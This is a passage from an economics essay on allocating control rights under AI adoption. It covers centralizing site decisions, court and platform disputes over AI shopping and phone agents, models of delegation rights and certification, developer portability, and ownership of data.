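Brynjolfsson and Hitzig again present the condition as sufficient, not necessary, since a large enough investment by headquarters can justify central ownership at a lower λ. But the condition is less reliable when K is below N. It compares the managers' total incentives, but five motivated managers and five discouraged ones are worth less than ten with the same average motivation. Suppose costs rise as in the earlier worked example, headquarters has nothing to invest, and each unit of a manager's work adds λv to the whole organization. With K at 5 and α at 0.2, central ownership is then better only if λ is above about 2.9, not 2.49.

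A utility in that position would do better to centralize only the five batteries that headquarters can follow and leave the other five to their managers, instead of centralizing everything. The model doesn't include such mixtures, but *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, a study of who buys information technology in companies with several sites, found that most companies are neither fully centralized nor fully decentralized. Centralization was more common where coordination within the company was more valuable, as the model predicts.

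If K rises only because one trader approves an AI system's decisions for all ten batteries, real authority may pass to the system rather than to headquarters. A shared system can also make the same mistake everywhere. If its forecast misses a price spike, all ten batteries may be charging at the cap, whereas ten managers would probably not all have made that error. The model does not include such losses, so an organization should subtract them from its estimate of the coordination gain.

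### Why AI could favour local control

AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that a franchise's headquarters often has the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to market the product and manage suppliers. Much of the local work is already in a manual. If AI codifies headquarters' knowledge, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

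Goldfarb also expects AI to let individuals do work that used to require whole departments, citing an experiment in which people working alone with AI matched teams without it. Both arguments correspond to a higher α in the model. If AI tools let the battery managers realize 60% of the value on their own, rather than 20%, the λ needed for central ownership rises from 1.24 to 1.73, even if headquarters can process every site.

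Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had considered the outward flow of knowledge and accept that it can make local control workable where it wasn't before, but they expect central ownership to work better where sites depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether coordination requires common ownership. Goldfarb's examples are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide payments, logistics and data analysis to sellers who still run their own businesses. If ten battery owners could get most of the gain from coordination by subscribing to a shared forecast, λ would be close to 1 and there would be little reason to put the batteries under one owner. That seems plausible for forecasts, but less so for decisions about which owner should give up a profitable evening to help another.

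Goldfarb's argument also requires wide access to AI, and he thinks AI will spread quickly, as the internet and mobile phones did. So far, access inside companies follows rank. In surveys of more than 30,000 US employees, Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* found that just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently in early 2026, compared with just over 20% of employees who manage nobody. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that some workers use AI in firms that have not adopted it. A site manager may therefore have more AI help than headquarters knows about, and her α may be higher than headquarters thinks.

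### What earlier technology did to control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their prediction partly with the growth of large firms. The market share of the four biggest US retailers, for example, rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But a firm's growth doesn't show who makes the decisions inside it. Their example of Mrs. Fields Cookies is more relevant. In the 1980s, the company's headquarters used software to instruct each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and left the shop's manager to carry out the plan.

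Trucking provides stronger evidence. Drivers who own their trucks have a reason to treat them gently, but they can refuse a return load that a dispatcher has found. A company that owns the truck can insist on the load, but its driver has less reason to take care of the engine. In the late 1980s, US trucking companies began installing on-board computers that recorded speed, braking and fuel use, so they could check how their employees drove.

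Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that driver ownership of trucks fell most where on-board computers spread fastest. They compared census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992, grouping the trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1% between the surveys, and they attribute between a quarter and a half of that decline to the computers. The higher estimate uses cargo type to predict which groups would adopt computers, in case some other change had caused both trends.

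One simpler estimate covering all 3,676 groups showed almost no effect. Baker and Hubbard explain that nearly half of these groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so the owner-driver share in those groups could not fall. Fuel use somewhat supports their explanation. On long hauls, trucks with recorders used less fuel than those without, and the difference was larger for employees than for owner-drivers, though this comparison was significant only at the 10% level.

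The computers centralized ownership by making a driver's care easier to check, so the company no longer needed to let him own the vehicle to motivate him. This differs from the reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. An AI system that monitors how a site manager treats a battery could also centralize ownership without learning anything she knows.

In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied how the same computers affected a related choice, whether companies with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired a carrier. They found that the features for monitoring drivers pushed hauls towards companies' own trucks, whereas the features for matching trucks to loads pushed them towards outside carriers.

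In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) found a similar split among manufacturers. Their theory is that plant managers solve more problems themselves when they can easily look up answers, but leave more to headquarters when they can easily ask for help. They combined data on software with telephone interviews at about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing.

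Managers of plants with enterprise resource planning, software that brings together a company's data on orders, stock, staff and finance, had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than managers of otherwise similar plants. Managers of plants with an intranet, which makes it easier to communicate within the company, had about 0.19 less. To test whether the technologies caused these differences, Bloom and colleagues relied on two predictors of adoption. Firms near the German headquarters of SAP, the leading seller of planning software, were more likely to have such software, and the cost of the data lines used for intranets differed between countries. Both tests found effects in the same direction as the original estimates but much larger. Bloom and colleagues admit that distance and line costs predicted adoption less well than they would have liked.

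An AI system can do both jobs. It resembles the planning software if it answers the battery manager's questions on site, and the intranet if it sends her data to headquarters and returns instructions. So knowing that a company has adopted AI doesn't show whether control will become more central or more local.

Studies of data analysis also disagree. *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) examines more than 25,000 US manufacturing plants. An earlier version, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, compares 2010 with 2015 and reports that headquarters decided what data to gather, which was associated with less delegation to the plants. But *HR analytics* (Lehmann, 2026) finds that Swiss organizations that analyse data about their staff delegated more operational and strategic decisions than others did. Differences in country,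 type of data or management style could explain the disagreement. Both results are correlations, and Lehmann's method adjusts only for measured differences between organizations.

None of these technologies could run a site the way current AI agents can. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes, on theoretical rather than empirical grounds, that decisions will become more centralized and most jobs less autonomous as AI systems improve and accumulate data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave the question of whether AI adoption shifts decisions within firms to future research. Still, the older evidence gives good reason to ask what a system will be used for before predicting who will gain control.

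### Who gains when AI codifies knowledge

Centralizing control can increase the total surplus while leaving the local manager with none of it. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of a wholesaler who needs a retailer's knowledge of local customers. Both put in effort that no contract can specify, and they split the revenue evenly. If the best possible surplus is 100, they produce only 75 and get 37.5 each. Once software provides the retailer's knowledge, the wholesaler can hire the retailer for a wage that only compensates her for her effort. The surplus rises to 100, and the wholesaler keeps all of it.

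A retailer who expects this has a reason to keep her knowledge out of the system. The wholesaler could pay her 37.5 for it and still gain 25, but would have to promise the money before the software learned what she knows. An employer that asks site managers to train their own replacement without paying them for it should expect them to record little of what they know.

Neither this example nor Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model includes an AI provider. In both, codified knowledge goes to the wholesaler or headquarters. In practice, it may be stored in a provider's AI model that the customer can use but not copy. Neither paper shows who gains in that case.

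In the wholesaler example, suppose no other model has the retailer's knowledge, and the provider can demand half the revenue after the wholesaler has paid for all the effort. The wholesaler then cuts back on effort, and the surplus falls to 75 again.

| Who holds the local knowledge | Total surplus | Wholesaler | Retailer | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | None involved |
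| Wholesaler | 100 | 100 | 0 | None involved |
| Provider, with no substitute | 75 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

The wholesaler is now worse off than when it bargained with the retailer, because it has replaced one indispensable party with another and must also pay for the retailer's work. The exact figures depend on the even split and on the provider making no further investment. If the wholesaler could take the codified knowledge to another supplier, it would keep more of the 100. A headquarters that takes decisions away from its site managers should therefore find out whether it will hold the knowledge itself or depend on a provider.

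### Questions to answer before centralizing a decision

A manager can rarely measure λ, α and K exactly, but can find out enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

1. **What would headquarters do differently if it decided for all the sites together?** Replay last year's decisions and estimate the gain, after subtracting the cost of a mistake that hits every site at once. If a shared forecast would achieve most of the gain, the sites can keep the decision.
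2. **How much could the local manager achieve alone?** Give her the same AI tools as headquarters before answering, because they may raise her α.
3. **Can someone at headquarters run the site from the record alone?** Try it in a simulation for a normal week and for the strangest day of the past year, without letting anyone phone the site.
4. **How many sites can headquarters follow at the busiest hour?** Count only those where a person could explain what the system is doing. Centralize these first.
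5. **Can the decision wait for headquarters?** Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions local, because signals take time and connections fail. A battery needs someone or something on site that can stop it when the line is down.
6. **Who receives the AI system's output, and what happens if the site disagrees?** *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) recommends checking whether frontline workers can act on the system's advice themselves or whether it goes to a supervisor, and whether there is a procedure for resolving disagreements between people and the AI.
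7. **Who will learn the next thing about the site?** Batteries age and markets change, so codified knowledge goes out of date. If the manager no longer gains from studying the site, headquarters has to pay her to do it or accept that its record will get worse.
8. **Could headquarters take the codified knowledge to another provider?** If not, the organization should settle the terms for keeping access to it while the site managers still work there and can still run the batteries themselves.

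## Choosing who controls an agent inside a user's account

A headquarters that takes decisions away from its site managers can give its AI system access to its own batteries, but a person who wants an AI agent to shop or answer messages for her has to let it into an account that another company runs. The account's terms cover what she may do there, such as place an order, but it is often unclear whether she may have a machine do it for her. Companies in the United States and China have been fighting over who decides.

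### Amazon and Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant that can find products on Amazon and buy them through the user's account. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept the Assistant out of its customers' accounts, but on 4 August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Amazon had relied on federal and Californian computer-crime laws. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The judges held that an AI agent is a tool and that the user is the person who accesses Amazon's computers.

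This conclusion depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the court relied on Perplexity's servers never having communicated directly with Amazon's. An agent that visits Amazon from its provider's own servers might therefore fare worse.

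Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling favored users but did not establish a right to delegate to an agent. It concerned a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the lower court. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, and the judges did not order it to make its site work with the Assistant.

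### WeChat and Doubao

ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, released as a preview on a Nubia phone in December 2025, can read a phone's screen and tap buttons as a person would. *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026) recounts that within days WeChat was logging out some people who used the assistant to operate it, and that ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to do so. WeChat replied that it had done nothing special and that its existing security controls might have reacted. In January, Pony Ma, the chairman of WeChat's owner Tencent, called it extremely unsafe and irresponsible to record users' screens and send the recordings to the cloud, according to 银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (2026).

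ByteDance launched a consumer version in September 2026 and asked app developers whether they objected. Under its new protocol, a developer can refuse automation for a whole app, a page or a single action. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) reports that 65 of the apps that had refused by mid-October, including WeChat, belonged to Tencent and 23 belonged to Alibaba. ByteDance did not publish the developers' reasons. It promised not to automate these apps and to gradually extend automation to others, so the assistant may operate an app whose developer doesn't answer.

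A rival assistant from the AI company StepFun has the opposite default and uses only functions that an app has opened to it. Nearly a hundred companies have agreed to work with it, according to 虎嗅网's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026), but they decide what it can do in their apps. The delivery company Meituan, for example, opened its errand service but not its food deliveries. WeChat is not a partner.

ByteDance still had trouble after asking permission. From 24 September, some owners of the new phone reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was logging them out. ByteDance's team said that the assistant had not operated the game, and the cause remains unconfirmed. If Tencent's security software was reacting to the phone itself, users could lose access to an app just by owning a device with an agent on it.

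Chinese courts may also be less favourable to agents. On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the developer of a different, open-source agent to stop offering it while an unfair-competition case continued. 钛媒体's *智能体第一案，判了什么* interprets the order as requiring permission from both the user and the platform. It also cites the order Amazon won in March as evidence that American and Chinese courts agree, but the Ninth Circuit has since cancelled Amazon's order.

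Platforms have good and bad reasons to refuse an agent, and a refusal alone doesn't show whether a platform is protecting its users or its revenue. Refusing an agent can protect people who never agreed to let it read their WeChat messages. It can also protect the advertisements and recommendations that a shopping app sells, which an agent bypasses when it picks a product for its user. An AI engineer quoted in the 虎嗅网 article thinks that commissions are negotiable, but that companies are very reluctant to give up customer relationships, data and the power to recommend products. Tencent also has its own AI business to protect. In June, it began letting the developers of small apps inside WeChat open their services to AI on WeChat's terms.

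### A right to delegate

*Delegation Rights*, by the economists Yukun Zhang and Kemu Xu, treats the disputed permission as a separate residual control right. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorize an automated agent to do only what she may already do by hand. She remains the account holder and can withdraw the permission at any time. The platform keeps its servers, code and data, and the right doesn't entitle anyone to copy that data or bypass the platform's security.

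Zhang and Xu compare three ways to allocate control over delegation. Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent. Under user control, it may not refuse an agent that the user has authorized. Under certified delegation, it may refuse an authorized agent only if the agent fails to meet a published standard. Certification here moves a control right from the platform to the user, in addition to its usual role of assuring buyers that a product is safe.

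### How a veto weakens investment

The user, the agent provider and the platform each invest before they bargain. The user sets up her tasks and preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform maintains its infrastructure and security. Call these investments u, a and p. In the main example, all three parties together produce

V = 10 × u^0.2 × a^0.3 × p^0.25.

Automation also causes expected harm, such as fraud or leaked data, of

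K = 0.15 / (1 + 2a).

The provider's investment therefore raises output and lowers harm at the same time.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, as headquarters and its site managers did. Write G for V − K, and UA, UP and AP for what each pair could produce without the third party. The payoffs before investment costs are

- user: (2G + UA + UP − 2AP)/6
- provider: (2G + UA + AP − 2UP)/6
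- platform: (2G + UP + AP − 2UA)/6.

Who controls the agent affects only UA, the joint fallback of the user and the provider. If the platform can refuse the agent, the user and the provider can do nothing together without the platform's consent, so UA is zero. If the user has control, the two can still run the agent without the platform's cooperation, though less well, and UA is 2.5 × u^0.2 × a^0.3.

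This fallback gives the user and the provider more reason to invest, because each gains a sixth of whatever an extra unit of investment adds to UA. A veto removes that reward and leaves both open to hold-up by the platform.

Even under user control, the provider does too little to prevent harm, because it pays the whole cost but gets only a third of the benefit, which all three parties share through G. Returning the veto to the platform would not correct this, because the provider's share would still be a third. If the harm falls on people outside the bargain, such as the user's WeChat contacts, the provider may count even less than a third of it.

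### What the example shows

Welfare in the table is output minus expected harm and the cost of the three investments. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any real platform. The fifth row comes from solving their equations again, and the other rows contain their published figures.

| | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation | Best possible |
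|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's investment | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.75 |
| Provider's investment | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
| Platform's investment | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Output, as published | 9.46 | 9.65 | 11.52 | 12.39 |
| Output, from the equations | 10.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| Welfare | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 | 10.90 |

The published output levels cannot be right. Putting the best-possible investments into the formula for V gives about 16.8, not 12.39. Those investments cost about 5.9, and subtracting that from 12.39 leaves 6.5, far below the stated welfare of 10.90. The welfare figures follow from the equations, so their ordering holds under these assumptions. Their levels have no meaning outside the example.

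Moving control from the platform to the user raises the provider's investment only slightly, from 1.01 to 1.08, because the provider's share of what its last unit of effort adds to output rises only from about 38% to 42%. Even if the user and the provider could do without the platform's cooperation, that share would be little more than half.

Certification does much better, mainly because it requires the provider to invest 1.96, far more than it would choose. If a regulator imposed the same requirement but left the platform's veto in place, welfare would reach about 9.78. That is a gain of about 1.00 over platform control, compared with 1.08 under certification, so protecting the user's right to delegate adds only 0.08.

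The provider's investment makes an agent both safer and more productive, and most of the gain comes from the higher productivity. According to the formula for K, raising the investment from 1.01 to 1.96 reduces expected harm only from about 0.05 to 0.03. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their single variable cannot separate the two effects. Real certification might require audit logs and limits on how often an agent contacts a site, which would make the agent safer but not much better at shopping. In the example, a standard that improved only safety could at most eliminate the 0.05 of expected harm.

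Providers might also decline to certify, because certifying lowers their profit. With the other investments held at their certified levels, the equations give the provider a profit of about 1.18 if it meets the standard and 1.41 if it stays uncertified. Zhang and Xu also find that the best standard is too strict for providers to adopt voluntarily, and suggest subsidies or reduced liability. Slightly loosening the standard may be simpler than either. If certification required an investment of 1.75, certifying would be worthwhile for the provider and welfare would still be about 9.82.

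These figures leave out the cost of testing agents, monitoring them and settling disputes. If that cost exceeded 0.87, user control would be better than certification at the stricter standard.

### When platform control could win

In the main example, user control raises all three investments, each of which is too low under platform control. It also reduces harm slightly, because the provider invests more. To find cases where platform control is better, Zhang and Xu raise the baseline risk from 0.15 to 0.50 and assume that under user control only 15% of the provider's investment goes into safety. They then vary how much the agent and the platform contribute to output. User control is better in 54% of the combinations and platform control in 46%, mostly those where the platform contributes a lot and the agent little.

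The result for platform control depends on the assumption that providers neglect safety once they no longer need the platform's permission. That may be true, especially of providers with no reputation to lose, but the model doesn't explain why.

Two further simulations use features of the real disputes. In the one modelled on Amazon and Perplexity, Zhang and Xu assume $50 billion a year is at stake. User control is worth $0.52 billion a year more than platform control, and certification adds another $2.80 billion. In the one modelled on WeChat and Doubao, they assume $30 billion is at stake. User control is worth only $0.07 billion more, and certification adds $1.05 billion. These amounts are not estimates for the actual companies. In the second simulation, lower risk accounts for only $0.05 billion of the gain, although privacy is supposed to be the main concern. Someone who thinks exposing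 private messages does serious harm would have to assume much more harm in the model before using it to judge WeChat.

In this model, as in the basic ownership model, the parties always reach a deal, so the platform never uses its veto, although WeChat has done so in practice. In the main example, if the platform shut out the agent after everyone had invested, the user and the platform could produce about 6.3 by hand, compared with 10.5 with the agent. The loss, about 4.2, is 20 times the difference in welfare between platform and user control. The strongest reason to limit a platform's veto may therefore be that bargaining sometimes fails.

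### Letting developers take their work elsewhere

Some developers build agents on platforms that connect those agents to customers, tools and each other. A developer might create a purchasing agent, link it to hundreds of suppliers and build up a record of completed orders. The platform can then raise its fees or send customers to its own agent. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, asks whether the platform should let the developer take this work to a competing platform.

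In Xie's model, one platform first commits to how much developers may take with them when they leave and how reliably it will document their work. A second platform then decides how much of an imported record to recognize. After developers invest, the first platform sets its fees, which it cannot promise in advance because computing costs and security risks may change. A developer who can leave with something valuable has some protection against high fees, while the platform remains free to change its terms.

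A small example shows why a platform might offer this voluntarily. Suppose each unit of a developer's investment brings in 10, and investing e units costs the developer e²/2. The platform later raises its fee until the developer is just willing to stay, so the developer keeps only what the work would earn elsewhere, say r per unit. The developer therefore invests r units, and the platform earns

(10 − r) × r.

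If r is 2, the platform earns 16. If portability raises r to 5, the platform earns 25, because it takes a smaller share of a much larger total. The developer's profit rises from 2 to 12.5. Raising r further would reduce the platform's earnings, to 16 when r is 8. A platform whose developers could already earn 5 elsewhere would have no reason to offer portability.

Xie also considers how agents affect one another. An agent that verifies payments may earn little itself, but it lets purchasing agents complete orders that they could previously only recommend. The platform collects fees on those orders too, so it has another reason to encourage the payment agent's developer to invest.

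Portability also has drawbacks. Competitors can benefit from work done on the first platform, and records may be false, out of date or full of other people's data. In the example, if the platform lost 3 in business to competitors for each unit of r, it would prefer an r of 3.5. That would be too closed for society, because competitors gain most of what the platform loses. The platform can also be too open. If moving agents caused outsiders real harm of 6 for each unit of r, such as through security failures, an r of 4 would be best for society, but a platform that lost no business to competitors would still choose 5.

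A developer gains nothing from exporting a record that no other platform trusts. Better verification makes other platforms more likely to accept the record and reduces the harm from false ones. But it also makes leaving easier, so the platform loses more business and has to give developers a larger share. Xie finds that better verification justifies more portability only if the gains in safety and investment exceed these losses. The main alternative, a promise to cap fees, protects developers even if they have nowhere else to go, but it prevents the platform from adjusting when its costs change.

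Portability would not have settled either dispute. Perplexity and ByteDance can already take their agents elsewhere, but a shopper's account stays with Amazon and a user's conversations stay on WeChat. Portability helps a developer whose work is tied to one agent platform, provided another platform will recognize that work. A user who wants an agent to work in an existing account needs a right to delegate, which a right to export her personal data would not give her. Xie's results are also theoretical, and the main model leaves out platforms that favour their own agents.

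### What favours each holder

The user should usually control delegation when the agent does most of the useful work, mistakes mainly affect her, and she can reverse them. Comparing prices is a good example. The platform also has a strong commercial interest in refusing such an agent, so its objections deserve less weight.

Platform control is easier to justify when an agent can harm people who never authorized it, nobody can verify its safety, and doing the task by hand takes little effort. An agent that reads group chats and sends replies fits this description better than one that looks for cheap shoes. But the platform should have to give evidence of the risk, particularly if it allows its own AI to do the same thing.

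Certification makes sense between these cases, when an agent is valuable, its risks are serious and an outsider can test for them. The decision should depend on the task rather than the app. Zhang and Xu recommend that permission to compare products not include permission to pay, and that permission to summarize messages not include permission to send them. A shopping agent might therefore need only a light check to search Amazon but a strict one to buy anything there.

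### Who should run certification

A platform knows its own security systems best and can update its tests quickly. But a platform that certifies agents could use the standard to bring back its veto, for example by adding a requirement that only its own assistant can meet. Zhang and Xu think platforms with little reason to exclude low-risk agents could certify them. Neither Amazon nor Tencent seems disinterested enough to certify agents that could divert its customers.

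A government agency would have fewer commercial conflicts of interest but might not keep up with changes in agents and apps. Independent auditors under public supervision look like the best choice for disputes like these. The public authority would publish the standard and hear appeals, and the platform would contribute technical tests without deciding who passes. Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the providers choose and pay them, so the authority could assign auditors itself and fund them through a fee on all applicants.

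Auditors also need to measure risk accurately. The best standard in the main example limits expected harm to 0.0305. Suppose an auditor's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.005, and a provider wants a 95% chance of passing. The provider must then reduce true expected harm to about 0.022, which takes an investment of 2.87 instead of 1.96. Welfare would fall to about 9.1, barely above its level under user control. Loosening the standard would reduce this burden but let more unsafe agents pass.

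The standard should cover what an auditor can check: whether the user authorized the task, whether revoking permission stops the agent, what data the agent collects, how heavily it loads the site, and whether an outsider could reconstruct a mistake from its logs. The provider should also accept liability when its agent exceeds the user's instructions. A platform must still be able to suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but it should record its reasons, and the suspension should expire unless a reviewer upholds it.

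## Choosing who decides on unforeseen uses of data

A certified shopping agent that follows its user's instructions perfectly can still leave a detailed record of what she compared, rejected and bought. Eventually someone will think of a use for that record that nobody mentioned when she authorized the agent. The same happens with factory sensor readings, website photographs and hospital notes. Whoever has the right to decide on such uses holds the residual control right over the data.

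### Why permissions run out

Consent forms and licences, like other contracts, cannot cover uses that nobody foresaw. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a licence also cannot list every combination with other data, although much of the value and risk comes from combinations. With 20 datasets, there are more than a million ways to combine two or more of them.

AI developers have trained models on a large stock of old data, a use that few agreements had mentioned. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) describes how text and pictures on the internet became a valuable input before anyone had settled who could use them. In 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and Getty Images sued Stability AI for training on its photographs. OpenAI replied that American law allows such training as fair use. OpenAI has since tried to stop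 competitors from training on its own models' output.

Beraja and Yuchtman expect more of these conflicts wherever AI makes a neglected resource valuable. They expect some innovators to make large profits, followed by lawsuits and then political fights over the rules. Genetic data are another example. In 2018, the testing company 23andMe gave the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline access to its customers' data for drug research. Companies like 23andMe typically claim such rights in their terms of service, and many customers may not know they have agreed.

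Until a court or legislature settles the matter, whoever holds the data usually decides in practice on unforeseen uses. *The Economics of Ownership, Access and Trade in Digital Data* (Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer, 2017) calls this de facto ownership and warns that it often splits data among many holders, each of whom can block a use that requires all the data.

### How data differ from a coal mine

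Sensor readings, unlike coal, are not used up, so ten companies can train models on the same readings at once. An owner gets bargaining power by excluding others, but excluding them from data may waste value, because their use would take nothing from the owner except perhaps a competitive advantage.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In that model, firms that own data share too little of it because they fear helping competitors. Consumers who own their data sell it to many firms, which comes close to the best outcome as long as selling costs little. A ban on all sales can be worse than either form of ownership. Because data can be copied, its holder can also profit from it without giving up control. Pistor (2020), in *Rule by Data*, argues that large technology companies repeatedly sell access to the same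 data while keeping it.

Data are also harder to take back than a mine, whose owner can stop the digging when a regretted deal ends. A person who regrets letting a company train a model on her data can ask the company to delete the files, but the model will still have learned from them, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must honour a valid objection despite that difficulty. She may therefore keep her formal authority over the data after losing most of her real authority.

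### Three possible holders

The company that has the data is the simplest choice. It knows what it holds, can act quickly, and often has the skills to make the data useful. The GDPR gives companies some of this discretion through "legitimate interests", a legal basis for using personal data without consent when the company's interests outweigh the person's. Companies in the EU rely on it more than on any other basis for AI training. The danger is that a company will exploit the people whose data it holds, because it keeps the profit from a new use while most of the harm falls on them, and the company is the first to weigh one against the other.

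The right to decide could instead belong to the person or business that the data describe. This protects them from uses they would have refused, but a company with a million customers then has to ask a million people about every new use. Few will read the request, because reading it takes time, the possible harm is distant, and one person's answer rarely changes anything. People then usually agree, and sometimes refuse, without thinking, which critics call consent fatigue.

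An experiment with gift cards in a shopping mall shows that people's privacy choices depend heavily on whether they start with the right to privacy. Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues gave some shoppers a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and others a $12 card that did not, and offered each group a swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 for anonymity. In the basic ownership model, the parties trade an asset to its best owner regardless of who has it first, but with privacy, most people seem to keep whatever the rules give them at the start.

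Individual consent also does not protect people who never gave it. If enough of a woman's neighbours share their shopping records, a company can predict her purchases without seeing her records. Her own data are then worth little in a negotiation, because the company would learn little from them that it could not already guess.

A third possibility is a fiduciary intermediary, an organization legally bound to act in the interest of the people it represents. It can read the requests, refuse the bad ones and bargain for those people as a group. The risk is capture, in which the intermediary starts to serve the companies that want the data. Capture is especially likely if those companies pay its fees, and they have more to gain from it when the intermediary represents millions of people.

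### India's mixed answer

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives the right to decide on unforeseen uses mainly to the individual. Her consent covers only the stated purpose, and the Act has no equivalent of legitimate interests. If a bank wants to train a model on old customer records and the original consent did not cover training, it must ask again, anonymize the records thoroughly enough to take them outside the Act, or give up the idea. The Act has a closed list of uses that need no consent, such as medical emergencies. One item covers data that a person has volunteered for a specified purpose. It is unclear whether this extends to a closely related purpose, so the regulator that interprets it will in practice hold part of the right.

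To limit consent fatigue, the Act also creates consent managers, registered intermediaries that let people give, review and withdraw consent for many companies in one place. The rule on them took effect in November 2026, and the remaining rules take effect in stages until May 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the managers will stay loyal to their users. In an older Indian scheme for financial records, intermediaries called account aggregators may not see or sell the data they pass on, which removes one temptation, but the companies that request the data pay them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that an intermediary paid by one side will serve that side unless a regulator is likely to catch it.

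The Act leaves two large gaps in the individual's control. It exempts the state from many of the duties it imposes, so she has much less say over a ministry's new uses of her data than over a bank's. It also gives her no right to move her data to a competitor. In the ownership model's terms, she can exclude the company from a new use, but her fallback stays poor because she cannot easily use the data elsewhere.

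### When the company should own the data

In *The Ownership of Data*, Dosis and Sand-Zantman (2020) use the property-rights approach to work out when users should own their data and when the firm should. In their model, a single firm offers a service that generates data when people use it. The owner decides how much of the data to exploit. No contract can settle in advance how well the firm will process the data or how far it will exploit them.

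If the firm owns the data, it exploits all the data, even when the loss of privacy outweighs the gain, because that loss falls on its users. Heavy users foresee this and use the service less. If the users own the data, they sell only as much as is worth the loss of privacy. But the firm then has no reason to process data that others will sell, so the users can sell only raw data, which are worth less.

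Call the value of a unit of processed data α, the share of that value in the raw data δ, and the cost of processing a unit k. A user who has e units exploited suffers a loss of privacy worth γe²/2. Processing is worthwhile if α − k is greater than δα, or

α > k/(1 − δ).

If α is below this value, users should own the data, since the firm would not process them anyway. If α is above both this value and k + γ, the firm should own them, because exploiting every unit is then worth the loss of privacy. If processing adds a lot of value, there is a range between the two limits, and ownership should pass from users to the firm at some value of α within it.

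Suppose δ is 0.4, k is 0.3 and γ is 0.6. Users should own the data when α is below 0.5, and the firm should own it when α is above 0.9. Between those values, the model's equations can be solved to show that firm ownership becomes better at an α of about 0.55, both for the firm's profit and for users' welfare. Users benefit when the firm owns valuable data because it lowers its fees to attract them.

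Dosis and Sand-Zantman also let the firm sell a private version of the service, in which it gives up the right to exploit the data. This makes ownership by the firm preferable in more cases, provided customers can trust the firm to keep its promise.

The condition is hard to apply to an unforeseen use because nobody knows what α will be. It is more useful as a reason to ask whose work makes the data valuable. In the model, it is always the firm's. Users produce data just by using the service and cannot improve the data by taking more care.

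### A dairy farm and its milking robots

A business often does a lot of work on its own data. For example, a dairy farm might buy milking robots that record each cow's yield, temperature and movement, and the supplier might train a model on these records to detect illness early. The model learns much more if the farm notes which cows turned out to be ill, with what, and when. But it is hard to write a contract that requires the farm to take careful notes or the supplier to train the model carefully.

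The farm can withhold its notes and its permission. If the records sit on the supplier's servers, the supplier can withhold the records and the model. This example uses the same numbers as the battery example so that the two can be compared. The farm invests x, as the deployer did, and the supplier invests y, as the provider did. A party that can use the data without the other has the owner's fallback, which is 60% of what its own effort adds. Otherwise, its fallback is zero.

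Only one party could own the battery, but both can have a copy of the data. With a copy each, their fallbacks are 6x and 3.6y. The farm receives

6x + ½(10x + 6y − 6x − 3.6y) = 8x + 1.2y,

and the supplier receives 2x + 4.8y. The farm therefore invests 8 and the supplier 4.8.

| Who can use the data if talks fail | Farm's investment | Supplier's investment | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier only | 5 | 4.8 | 54.8 |
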